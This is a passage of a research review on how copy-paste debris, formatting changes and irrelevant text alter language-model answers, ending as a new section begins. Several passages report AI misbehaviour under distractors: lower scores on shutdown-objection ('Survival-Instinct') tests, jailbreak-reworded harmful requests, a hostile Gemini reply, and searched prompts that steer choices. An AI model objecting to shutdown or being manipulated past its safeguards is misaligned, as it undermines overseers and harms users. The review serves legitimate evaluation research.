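To test whether copy-paste debris changes a model's answers, researchers take questions with known answers, alter only the formatting and compare the scores. Their results range from no measurable effect to differences of more than 70 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from real differences between models, and some probably comes from how the researchers scored the replies.

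### Separators, casing and spacing

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that formats the same prompt in many equivalent ways and measures how much accuracy changes. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new question, with labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". FormatSpread varied the labels' capitalization, the punctuation after them, the spaces and line breaks between parts, and the numbering of answer options. The passages stayed the same. The "spread" for a task is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

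The median spread was 7.5 points across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random formats. The largest spread was 76 points, for one task on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats.

The direction of these effects was hard to predict. In one task, adding a space after the double colon in each label raised accuracy from 8% to 64%. In another, removing that space raised it from 42% to 62%. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so users could not rely on any single "clean" layout.

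These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. They also reflect a developer's choice of template, which affects every question in a test in the same way, whereas debris differs from one paste to the next.

Newer models were still sensitive to separators. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between solved examples, trying 30 symbols, including commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Larger size did not reliably reduce the gap, which on a test of common sense was 29.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70B version.

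GPT-4o's MMLU accuracy varied by 45.6 points depending on the separator, mostly because of the question mark. Accuracy was 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", and it averaged 69% over all separators. Given the standard deviation that Su and colleagues report, the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, added a single space to the start or end of prompts for ChatGPT. More than 500 of 11,000 answers changed, but accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. Almost as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Random sampling is an unlikely cause because the model always chose the most likely token, though the outputs of hosted models can still vary slightly between runs.

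### Brittlebench

Most of this work used small or old models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, so even the commercial models are not the newest. They altered questions from eight existing benchmarks, six of which are multiple-choice (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA). The other two are HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

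The alterations fall into four groups.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted small words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Prompt padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Prompt augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | Three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o |

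The word-level settings are severe. Each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and in the separate merging test, 30% of words are candidates. In the ten-word statement about ocean tides, these settings would produce about five misspelled words or three merges. The student's pasted version had one fused pair, "maincause".

The altered questions nearly always remained answerable. GPT-5 checked 2,400 of them for lost information and found only five failures, including one where a split in "greater than" changed the logic. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

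The table shows how many points of accuracy three of the models lost on the multiple-choice questions, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy on clean prompts | Worst drop from stray characters at the edges | Worst drop from typos, spacing and other word-level errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 0.77 | 9.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 1.87 | 6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 21.61 | 9.42 |

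Stray characters at the edges barely affected the commercial models on average but halved the accuracy of the small Llama model. Word-level errors lowered accuracy in all three models. The headline result that accuracy can fall by about 21% comes from the Llama figure of 21.61.

For each group, the table shows the drop for the variant with the largest average drop across the six benchmarks. At the edges, quotation marks were the worst variant for all three models. Among the word-level errors, typos were worst for GPT-5 and runs of spaces were worst for the other two. The typical drop was smaller. For example, merged words lowered Claude's score by 1.92 points.

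Picking the worst of several scores also exaggerates the damage, because some scores will be low by chance. Suppose none of the changes had any effect and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The worst of three scores would then be about 0.8 points too low on average, and the worst of six about 1.3. GPT-5's drop of 0.77 could easily be noise, but its drop of 9.32 is much too large.

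Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty in the 0.77 figure and got a 95% interval of 0 to 10.91. The upper limit could be that high only if stray characters lowered GPT-5's score by about 11 points or more on at least one benchmark. Gains on other benchmarks must have cancelled most of that loss.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it did very little thinking before it answered. They note that many testers use this setting to save computation, and that GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning. When they asked Claude to reason step by step, its average drop under three kinds of word-level error shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points, so more reasoning may not help GPT-5 much either.

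Real pastes often contain several kinds of debris at once, and Brittlebench includes a small test of combinations. On MMLU, pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by up to about 45 points. The order in which the software applied the two changes also affected the result, and the changes rarely cancelled each other out.

The programming results were the most extreme. Under word-level errors, Qwen3 32B's success rate on HumanEval fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the errors into their programs, which a quiz score would not have revealed. One wrote the variable "number" as "numbe r", so the program could not run although its logic was sound.

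### The brittleness score

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the prompt and how much from some questions simply being harder than others. They give each reply a score *Y* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If *D* stands for the question and *P* for the version of the prompt, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

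The term before the plus sign is the variance between the questions' average scores, which reflects difficulty. The term after it is the average variance within a question when only the prompt changes. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total.

Take two questions, each in four versions. A model answers question A correctly in all four versions and question B correctly in two.

- The eight scores have an average of 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
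- Question A's scores have a variance of 0, and question B's have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average, which is the prompt's part, is 0.125.
- The questions' average scores are 1 and 0.5. Their variance is 0.0625, which is the part due to difficulty.
- Brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

By this measure, the prompt accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

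The score is easy to misread because it is a share. If the test also contained a question C that the model got wrong in every version, brittleness would fall from two thirds to one third, although the answers to A and B would be no more stable. A high score therefore does not mean accuracy drops a lot. The score also depends on the changes the researchers chose, and harsher changes would raise it.

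Romanou and colleagues also ran each version of each prompt only once, which makes random variation look like an effect of the prompt. Suppose the model answers question B correctly half the time whatever the formatting, because of random sampling. Four runs of an identical prompt could produce two right answers, and the formula would attribute all of the variation to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the prompt's part as an upper limit. They also derive a version of the formula with a third part for random variation between runs, but using it would require several runs per prompt.

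### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Suppose the correct answer is "B" and a model replies "the second option". A person would accept this, but software that looks only for the letter would mark it wrong. If a new format leads the model to phrase its answers differently, measured accuracy can fall even though the answers are still correct.

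To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks. They scored replies with conventional automatic rules where these were available, and also with a second language model that compared each reply with the correct answer. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the automatic rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (They also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 prompts and may be a misprint for 1.7.)

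The objection also applies to FormatSpread. In Sclar and colleagues' results, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points when software compared the start of the reply with the expected answer. Only 11% did so when the software checked which option the model assigned the highest probability. Hua and colleagues also consider the second method unreliable, so even the 11% may be too high.

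Their data still show some instability. People checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and for 73% of the questions all 12 versions were equally right or equally wrong. For the other 27%, at least one version changed the result. As with the extra space in the ChatGPT experiment, such changes can largely cancel out in an average, but they can still affect a student who asks a question only once.

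Brittlebench is open to the same objection, because its software counted an answer only if its letter was inside a special tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.87% with quotation marks around the prompt and 10.67% when the prompt also contained solved examples, both below the 25% expected from random guessing between four options. Many of its replies probably had no answer that the software could read, so the drop of 21.61 points is poor evidence that the model had become worse at the questions.

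The evidence for an effect on Claude is better supported. The analysis of step-by-step reasoning left out questions for which the software could not find an answer. In that analysis, typos, deleted small words and extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning from 92.00% to 89.21%, the 2.79-point drop mentioned above. In the main results, the same three changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.11 points. The comparison is rough because accuracy on clean prompts also differs a lot, and leaving out those questions may remove cases in which the errors confused the model. But it suggests that rigid scoring explains part of Claude's drop and that a real loss of a few points remains.

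The two studies disagree less than their titles imply. Hua and colleagues tested different instructions and answer formats, but not typos or broken words. Brittlebench also found that paraphrases had little effect on seven of the eight models, whose worst drops were 1.18 points or less. GPT-5's worst drop was 5.66 points. The copied errors in the HumanEval programs are also real faults under any scoring method.

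### Training models to ignore the format

The simplest remedy, which needs no training, is to tell the model which separator the prompt uses. Su and colleagues found that this raised Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. It works for a developer who chose the separator, but not for a student who hasn't noticed the debris in their prompt.

A more general approach is to train a model on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of doing this on four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with kinds of task not seen in training. The most reliable method used only one wording in each small batch of training data. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score under the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with a reference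 answer.

Two other, more elaborate methods penalised the model for treating equivalent prompts differently, but they mostly did no better. The penalties helped on wordings like those in training but not on new tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, several methods lowered the score under the worst wording. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40–57% of performance.

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), looks for the cause in the training process. Each training example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same example pushed the value in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, so some of them cancel out.

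Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES handles these conflicts by first discarding the smallest 20% of adjustments for each wording. For each parameter, it then chooses the direction with the larger total adjustment and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random instead. On the two smallest models, these methods nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

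Sadrieh also explains why comparing average scores can miss the problem. Suppose a model answers question A correctly only with wording 1 and question B correctly only with wording 2. Both wordings score 50%, even though the wording determines whether each answer is correct. Across Sadrieh's tests, comparing only the averages hid an average of 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst wordings. Choosing one good template would therefore leave much of the sensitivity in place.

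Both training studies score answers mainly by word overlap, which can penalise a correct answer in unexpected words, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies here too. Sadrieh defends the choice, arguing that a chatbot in real use has to write an answer without a list of options to rank. The training data consisted of different wordings that people had written for each task. The same methods have not been tested on "Listen" or "TrueFalse".

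### Which changes resemble debris

Some of Brittlebench's changes are close to what careless copying produces. The detailed results list the drop in accuracy for each change separately, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change | Similar debris | Drop for GPT-5 | Drop for Claude Opus 4.5 | Drop for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged words | "maincause", "TrueFalse" | 3.78 | 1.92 | 2.45 |
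| Split words | Words broken across lines in a document | 3.55 | 1.90 | 6.28 |
| Runs of extra spaces | Gaps left by columns | 4.50 | 6.49 | 9.42 |
| Line breaks at the edges | Blank lines around a paste | 0.11 | −1.00 | 3.29 |
| Spaces at the edges | A trailing space | −0.83 | −1.46 | 3.56 |

Merged words are the closest match for a pasted quiz. They lowered these models' scores by about two to four points, but the test merged words far more often than the tides example does, so one fused pair would presumably matter less. Runs of spaces lowered scores further, but the settings seem to allow them after any letter, which would break up words, while a gap from a web page's column usually falls between words. The padding test does not cover blank lines in the middle of a message, where the long run in the Gemini conversation appeared.

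The remaining changes are less relevant to copy-paste debris. Typos mostly come from typing, although scanned documents contain similar errors. Copying too much of a page doesn't add a persona or paraphrase the prompt. Separators between solved examples are a concern for developers, except perhaps when someone pastes a list of answered questions.

These experiments leave out button labels, point values and menu text because they add words to the prompt, and added words can have their own effects. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found unrelated instructions that steered models' answers. An exam-like layout might also lead a model to treat a real request as a test, which is a separate question from accuracy.

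All the experiments in this section score answers for correctness or for overlap with a correct answer, so an abusive reply would only count as a wrong answer. An analysis that leaves out unreadable replies, as the Claude analysis does, would drop it from the data.

The Claude analysis includes 247,612 stored replies that were scored, some of them to clean prompts. Someone with access to these and to the unreadable replies could still search them directly for anomalous outputs. Finding none would rule out a rate above about one in 80,000 for this mix of prompts, at 95% confidence.

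## Experiments that add irrelevant or pasted text

A model given a prompt with a stray button label has to determine whether the label is part of the task. Researchers have tested the effects of added text ranging from a single typed remark to a hundred unrelated documents. Some additions had almost no effect, while others cut a model's test score by more than half. The most harmful text usually resembled the text the model needed.

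### A remark that ends up in the edited text

Panthi and colleagues studied a mistake they call absorption, in which a model works the user's own remark into the pasted text it was asked to edit. Each of their test messages has three parts: an editing instruction, the pasted text, and a short comment that asks for nothing. Here is one of their instructions and one of their comments, with an invented sentence as the pasted text:

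```
Improve the following passage for clarity and correctness.
Return only the revised passage.

The Moon's gravity are the main cause of ocean tides.
I barely slept last night.
```

A good reply changes "are" to "is" and leaves out the comment about the bad night. If the model returns both sentences, it has treated the comment as part of the text to correct, and the user might send the result to someone else without noticing.

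The 300 examples come from six public collections, 50 from each. Two collections contain code, and the others contain single sentences, longer prose, scientific paragraphs and technical forum posts. The casual comments come from a pool of only 24, including "My train was delayed again today" and "Oat milk lattes are overrated, honestly". Each example has one version without a comment and five that vary the comment or the boundary above it.

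Software scores each reply by extracting the edited text and searching it for the comment's most distinctive phrase, then for the same words in another order or form. For prose, a small language model also checks whether any sentence implies the comment's meaning. A match counts only if it does not also appear in the same model's reply to the version without a comment. A note to the user, such as "I left out your remark about sleep", does not count as absorption.

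The check for meaning matters because models sometimes rewrite the comment to make it fit. In a forum post, DeepSeek V4 Pro turned the remark about sleep into "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified".

The table shows the absorption rate, in per cent, for the three most advanced models and for the two with the highest and lowest rates when the comment was on the next line.

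| Model | Comment on the next line | Blank line before the comment | Markers around the pasted text | Markers plus an instruction | Comment that suits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |

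A blank line, which many people would use to separate their own words from a paste, did not significantly reduce absorption in any of the 20 models. Explicit markers before and after the pasted text reduced it significantly in 19. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which had little absorption to begin with.

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of examples. When the comment was on the next line or after a blank line, Claude absorbed it in 86% of the single-sentence edits but in none of the code edits. Single sentences make up a sixth of the examples but about 70% of the cases where Claude absorbed the comment. A benchmark with more code would have given Claude a much lower absorption rate.

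Most models were worse at separating a comment from the pasted text when the comment suited that text. When Panthi and colleagues put a code comment, such as a complaint about a program's "retry logic", below code, Claude's rate on the code examples rose from 0% to 81%. The new comments also differed in meaning, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from their form.

It is debatable how many of these cases are mistakes. A human editor who received the message about tides might also keep the second sentence, and a code comment below a function looks like part of the file. The rates reflect how misleading the text is more than how careless the models are. They may also be slightly low, because the researchers read many of the detected cases but had not finished checking for missed ones.

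Copy-paste debris is almost the reverse problem, because the unwanted words come from the page the user copied. But the label "Question 7" fits a quiz page at least as well as a comment fits code. A model asked to tidy a pasted quiz would probably keep the label, and sometimes the user would want it to.

### Unrelated dialogue before an exam question

An older experiment also compared marked and unmarked boundaries. Wang and colleagues placed one exchange from an unrelated ShareGPT conversation before each of 1,000 MMLU questions. In one version, the exchange was an earlier turn with the chat template's usual markers. In the other, they joined it directly to the question.

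ChatGPT-3.5 lost 3.8% with the markers and 7.5% without them. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, showed the same pattern. The result now has mainly historical value, and with 1,000 questions the gap could be partly due to chance. Markers helped these models separate the texts but some damage remained, which is consistent with the newer study on absorption.

### NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested newer models with far more added text. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets:

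- SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique require the model to find facts in documents.
- BBEH-Mini, AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond test logic, competition maths and graduate-level science.
- Self-Awareness, Survival-Instinct and BBQ are multiple-choice tests of what the paper calls alignment.
- The retail and airline parts of TauBench simulate customer service with software tools.

The model receives each question alone and with three kinds of distractor. The random documents are 100 encyclopedia-style articles, and the random chats are 20 conversations from WildChat. The "hard negatives" resemble the question but should not help answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them, but the fact-finding datasets came with their own.

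In NoisyBench, the distractor comes before the question and is usually more than 12,000 tokens long, hundreds of times longer than the tides message. Its prompts therefore resemble the input to a chatbot that searches the web, or a very long conversation, much more than a quiz with "Listen" above it.

This table gives each model's average score over the 11 datasets.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
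|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every distractor lowered every model's average, and hard negatives always lowered it the most. The 80% fall in the paper's headline comes from the small model in the last row, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest fall was 38.3%. The headline is therefore misleading when it attributes a fall of up to 80% to state-of-the-art models.

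The method of averaging also exaggerates the falls. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which for scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₁ is:

*H* = 11 / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*₁₁)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, which pulls the harmonic mean down. With hard negatives, the small model scored 0.8 on the retail test. This contributes 1.25 to a sum of about 1.74, so one dataset largely determines the result. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary average. The small model's score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45% rather than 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss is 29% rather than 38%.

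A distractor's similarity to the question seems to matter more than its length. Lee and colleagues grouped the distractors by similarity and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Mixing several kinds of distractor also did more harm than using one kind of the same total length. The effect of similarity may be relevant to the Gemini incident, because the student's last message contained two quiz items, and a second quiz item resembles the first much more than a button label does.

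To see whether more thinking helped, Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark in this comparison. Larger models handled the noise better, but among Qwen3 models the improvement nearly stopped at 14 billion parameters. Giving models tools such as a document search and a calculator raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on noisy ones, possibly because the models relied on whatever the tools returned.

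### Does random text make models misaligned?

Lee and colleagues also claim that random distractors alone can bypass a model's guardrails and cause misalignment. As evidence, they cite lower scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0 to 33.7.

Both low scores come from the hard negatives, which Gemini wrote for these questions. The two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with random chats. The two examples therefore do not support the claim.

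Other results in the same table support the claim better. Random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's Survival-Instinct score from 84.4 to 53.7, although hard negatives lowered it only to 82.5. Random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on the same test from 84.7 to 49.5, and Qwen3-4B's BBQ score from 82.0 to 54.0. Unrelated text can clearly change answers on these tests, but the size of the change varies a lot between models, with no obvious pattern.

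The tests also measure something narrower than "misalignment" suggests. A typical BBQ question mentions a lawyer and a bartender discussing their careers, then asks which did well in high school. The correct choice is "Cannot answer". In one published failure, a model with random documents in its prompt reasoned that stories tend to portray bartenders as poor students, and chose the lawyer. This choice shows a real bias, but the model also answered a question that didn't give enough information.

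Hard negatives make BBQ even harder to interpret. One question asks which of two parents strictly obeys their husband. When a hard-negative distractor was added to the prompt, the model cited a story from it in which the mother accepted her husband's view. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that changed the correct answer, but this one appears to supply evidence. A model that uses it may be relying too heavily on the prompt rather than showing prejudice.

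Survival-Instinct and Self-Awareness consist of multiple-choice questions that a language model helped to write, on subjects such as whether an AI would object to being switched off. A wrong answer is a statement about behaviour, and a model that gives one may never act that way. A wrong answer is also unlike an unprompted insult.

Random guessing probably doesn't explain the drops in score. Under the paper's scoring rules, a model seems to pass one of these questions if any of eight attempts is correct. With three options, guessing would pass 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%, of the questions. A score of 60.5 or 33.7 means that the model kept choosing wrong options, so the distractor must have pushed it towards them.

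The paper's own safety test contradicts the claim about guardrails. Lee and colleagues gave four models harmful requests that other software had reworded to get past safety training. Adding random documents or chats raised the average refusal rate in five of eight comparisons and lowered it in three. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.1% of the requests without added text, 49.0% with random documents and 43.1% with random chats. The added text did not make it more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers suspect that unrelated text makes the manipulation easier to notice, but they did not test this.

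### When an irrelevant word colours the reply

Added text can also affect a reply without making it wrong. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a sentence about a man who likes koalas and asked it to complete another about his favourite food. It answered "eucalyptus leaves". They use the term "semantic leakage" for this effect, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt shifts the reply towards related ideas. Idioms can have the same effect. After a sentence in which a woman "got cold feet" about speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she had an injured ankle.

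To measure leakage, they compared replies to 109 such prompts with replies to the same prompts without the extra idea. A "win" is a pair in which the reply to the longer prompt is closer in meaning to the added idea:

Leak-Rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Without leakage, the rate should be 50%. All 13 models scored higher, and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85% depending on which software measured the similarity. Two people compared replies from Llama 3 70B without knowing the purpose, and their judgments gave an average rate of 66.7%.

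These rates can make leakage seem more common than it is, because the expected rate without leakage is 50%. If a share *L* of the pairs show leakage and the rest split evenly, the rate is *L* + (1 − *L*)/2, so *L* is twice the rate minus 1. The human figure of 66.7% therefore implies that about a third of the pairs showed leakage. The prompts also make a model's answers unusually easy to influence, because the model has little to base a guess on besides one fact about the man.

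Later work adds some detail:

- *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) found leakage in small models too. It tended to increase with size, but not steadily.
- *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that leakage persists when the added idea concerns a different person from the one in the question. Four of its nine models leaked even more in that case.
- Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found that mood can leak as well as meaning. After a sentence about an angry phone call, a small Llama model wrote that a painting revealed "a dark secret". Negative sentences had more influence than positive ones, and larger models in the same family leaked less mood.

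*Guilt by Association* is the most relevant of these to pasted text, because debris is rarely about the person or thing in the user's question. If an idea can influence the reply just by appearing in the prompt, a pasted menu entry or advert could influence it.

The most recent models still leak information from the prompt when the task is open-ended. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and guessed which one had been written with that secret word in the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.6, the guesses were right 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, although the word never appeared in a story. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

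The same test on short jokes found no leakage, mainly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was. In five-paragraph essays, only one of the five main models leaked clearly. Leakage increased for all five when the word was in the user's message, where pasted text normally appears, instead of the developer's instructions.

This evidence makes it more plausible that the theme of elder abuse influenced Gemini's hostile reply, but it does not explain why Gemini abandoned the quiz. Leakage has far more room to appear in a long personal message than in an answer of "True" or "False", so it might account for what Gemini wrote once it had abandoned the quiz. In Llama models, leakage was also strongest when the software always chose the most likely token, so it is a common tendency, unlike the extremely rare hostile reply.

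### Irrelevant prompts chosen for their effect

Researchers can find much stronger effects by searching for them. In the work on "spurious prompts" mentioned earlier, Batorski and colleagues looked for instructions that were unrelated to a task but changed models' performance on it. For a set of maths problems, for example, the instructions could not contain words such as "number", "equation" or "calculate". The instructions typically described a persona, a ritual or a style of writing.

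The search resembles breeding:

1. A language model writes 24 candidate instructions, and a filter removes any that contain forbidden words.
2. The software tests the rest on sample questions and keeps the five best.
3. The language model writes 24 variations on those five, and the software tests them on new questions.
4. After three rounds of variation, the instruction that does best on a separate set of questions wins.

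On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, one of the winning instructions made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7% of the time without telling it to. A direct order to always pick the first answer did so 92.2% of the time. Instructions chosen to raise accuracy gave the same model an average of 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt.

The accuracy gain may partly reflect how answers were scored. With one of the general-purpose prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved 54% of GSM8K's school maths problems, while a model about a quarter of its size solved 66%. The larger model probably lost marks because its replies were too long or in the wrong format. An instruction about style could fix that without improving its maths. The shift to option A is more convincing, because the model had to change its choices.

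Steering towards other targets was less successful. Batorski and colleagues searched for instructions that would make Qwen3.5-27B give prime numbers as answers to GSM8K problems, but only 15.4% of its answers were prime, compared with 65.7% when it was directly told to give primes. They do not compare these figures with the share of prime answers under an ordinary prompt, so the instructions they found may have had no effect.

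They also tried near-gibberish made of digits, punctuation and unnatural strings of consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B did about as well with this (55.2%) as with the readable instructions for accuracy (54.4%), though the test seems to have only 90 questions, too few for small differences to be meaningful. But the near-gibberish could not reliably make the model choose option A (56.7%), so precise steering seems to need readable language.

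These results are weak evidence about accidental debris, because the search chose each instruction from up to 96 candidates. The chosen instructions also transferred poorly. OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on GSM8K with an instruction that suited medical questions, compared with 89.7% with the instruction found for GSM8K itself. Text chosen for one task can therefore greatly lower scores on another. All the tests used models with at most 27 billion parameters and presented the irrelevant text as an instruction to follow, which probably gives it a stronger effect than a fragment in a user's message would have.

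### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to clean the prompt first. Wang and colleagues had one model correct a noisy question before another answered it. When a quarter of the words contained typing errors, cleaning by ChatGPT-3.5 raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 44.6% to 51.0%, close to its 50.4% on clean questions.

Cleaning prompts with a weaker model can do more harm than good. When Mistral cleaned its own questions, it gained 3.0 points on the same noisy set but lost 3.8 points on questions that had no errors. Cleaning every prompt this way would help overall only if more than about 56% of prompts were that noisy. Llama 2 7B was worse, because it sometimes invented content or lost part of the question.

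Wang and colleagues tested this method on errors within the question but not on their unrelated dialogues. Removing whole passages is a different task because it requires deciding what the user needs. Lee and colleagues tried three methods that automatically rewrite or organise the prompt, and found little benefit. The methods often left some noise and sometimes removed information the model needed.

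**Warning the model** works well for a simple, specific mistake. When Panthi and colleagues added an instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers, they detected no absorption in ten of the 20 models. But on one set of 50 Python edits, the instruction left 16 of Claude's programs invalid, compared with none when the prompt had markers but no instruction. In eight of the 16, the only problem was that Claude had copied the markers into the program.

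Broader warnings are less reliable. Holtzman and West told models to avoid every theme associated with the secret word, and most of the models overcompensated. When the word was "patience", Claude wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off too fast. A reader could still detect the word's influence by looking for its opposite. For moods, Köprü and colleagues rule out prompting as a remedy in their abstract but recommend it in their introduction.

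**Marking the pasted part** has the best evidence among the remedies that need no training. It reduced Claude's absorption from 19.0% to 2.0% without producing any invalid programs. But Panthi and colleagues calculate that Claude Code's rule for marking long pastes would miss 100 of their 300 examples, including all 50 single-sentence edits, the group in which Claude absorbed most comments.

**Training** could in principle teach a model to separate a question from the debris within the same paste, which markers around the whole paste cannot do. Lee and colleagues built a training set of questions with distractors and compared several ways of using it. The scores below are averages with hard negatives, again calculated as harmonic means.

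| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Different prompt, no training | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Training on example answers | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reward for correct answers and for finding the relevant text | 33.4 | 44.4 |

Training on example answers made both models much worse, apparently because they lost existing abilities. The most successful method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), rewards the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt while it reasons. A second model checks whether the first model found the right passage. A model rewarded only for correct answers can get the full reward even if it ignores the prompt and answers from memory.

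RARE's benefit is smaller than the paper suggests. The largest gain reported for Qwen3-4B is 55%, with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is about 44.6, not the printed 55.5, which reduces the gain to about 25%. The untrained model's score also varies oddly. With random documents, it averages 35.7 in this experiment but 45.2 in the main results, which is slightly higher than the trained model's corrected score. For Qwen3-30B, the gains over no training were only 2% to 7%.

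RARE also improved scores on questions without distractors, so it does not seem to make models ignore useful text. For a pasted quiz, the same kind of reward would train a model to pick out the statement and its options and skip "Listen". Someone would first have to build training examples from real web pages, because Lee and colleagues used documents, chats and artificial distractors.

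## What tokens and attention reveal about stray fragments

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Other researchers have studied the steps in between, especially how text becomes tokens and how a model combines them. They found one well-documented way that website text can lead to anomalous output, and some reasons to think that most debris has little effect.

### How a lost space changes the tokens

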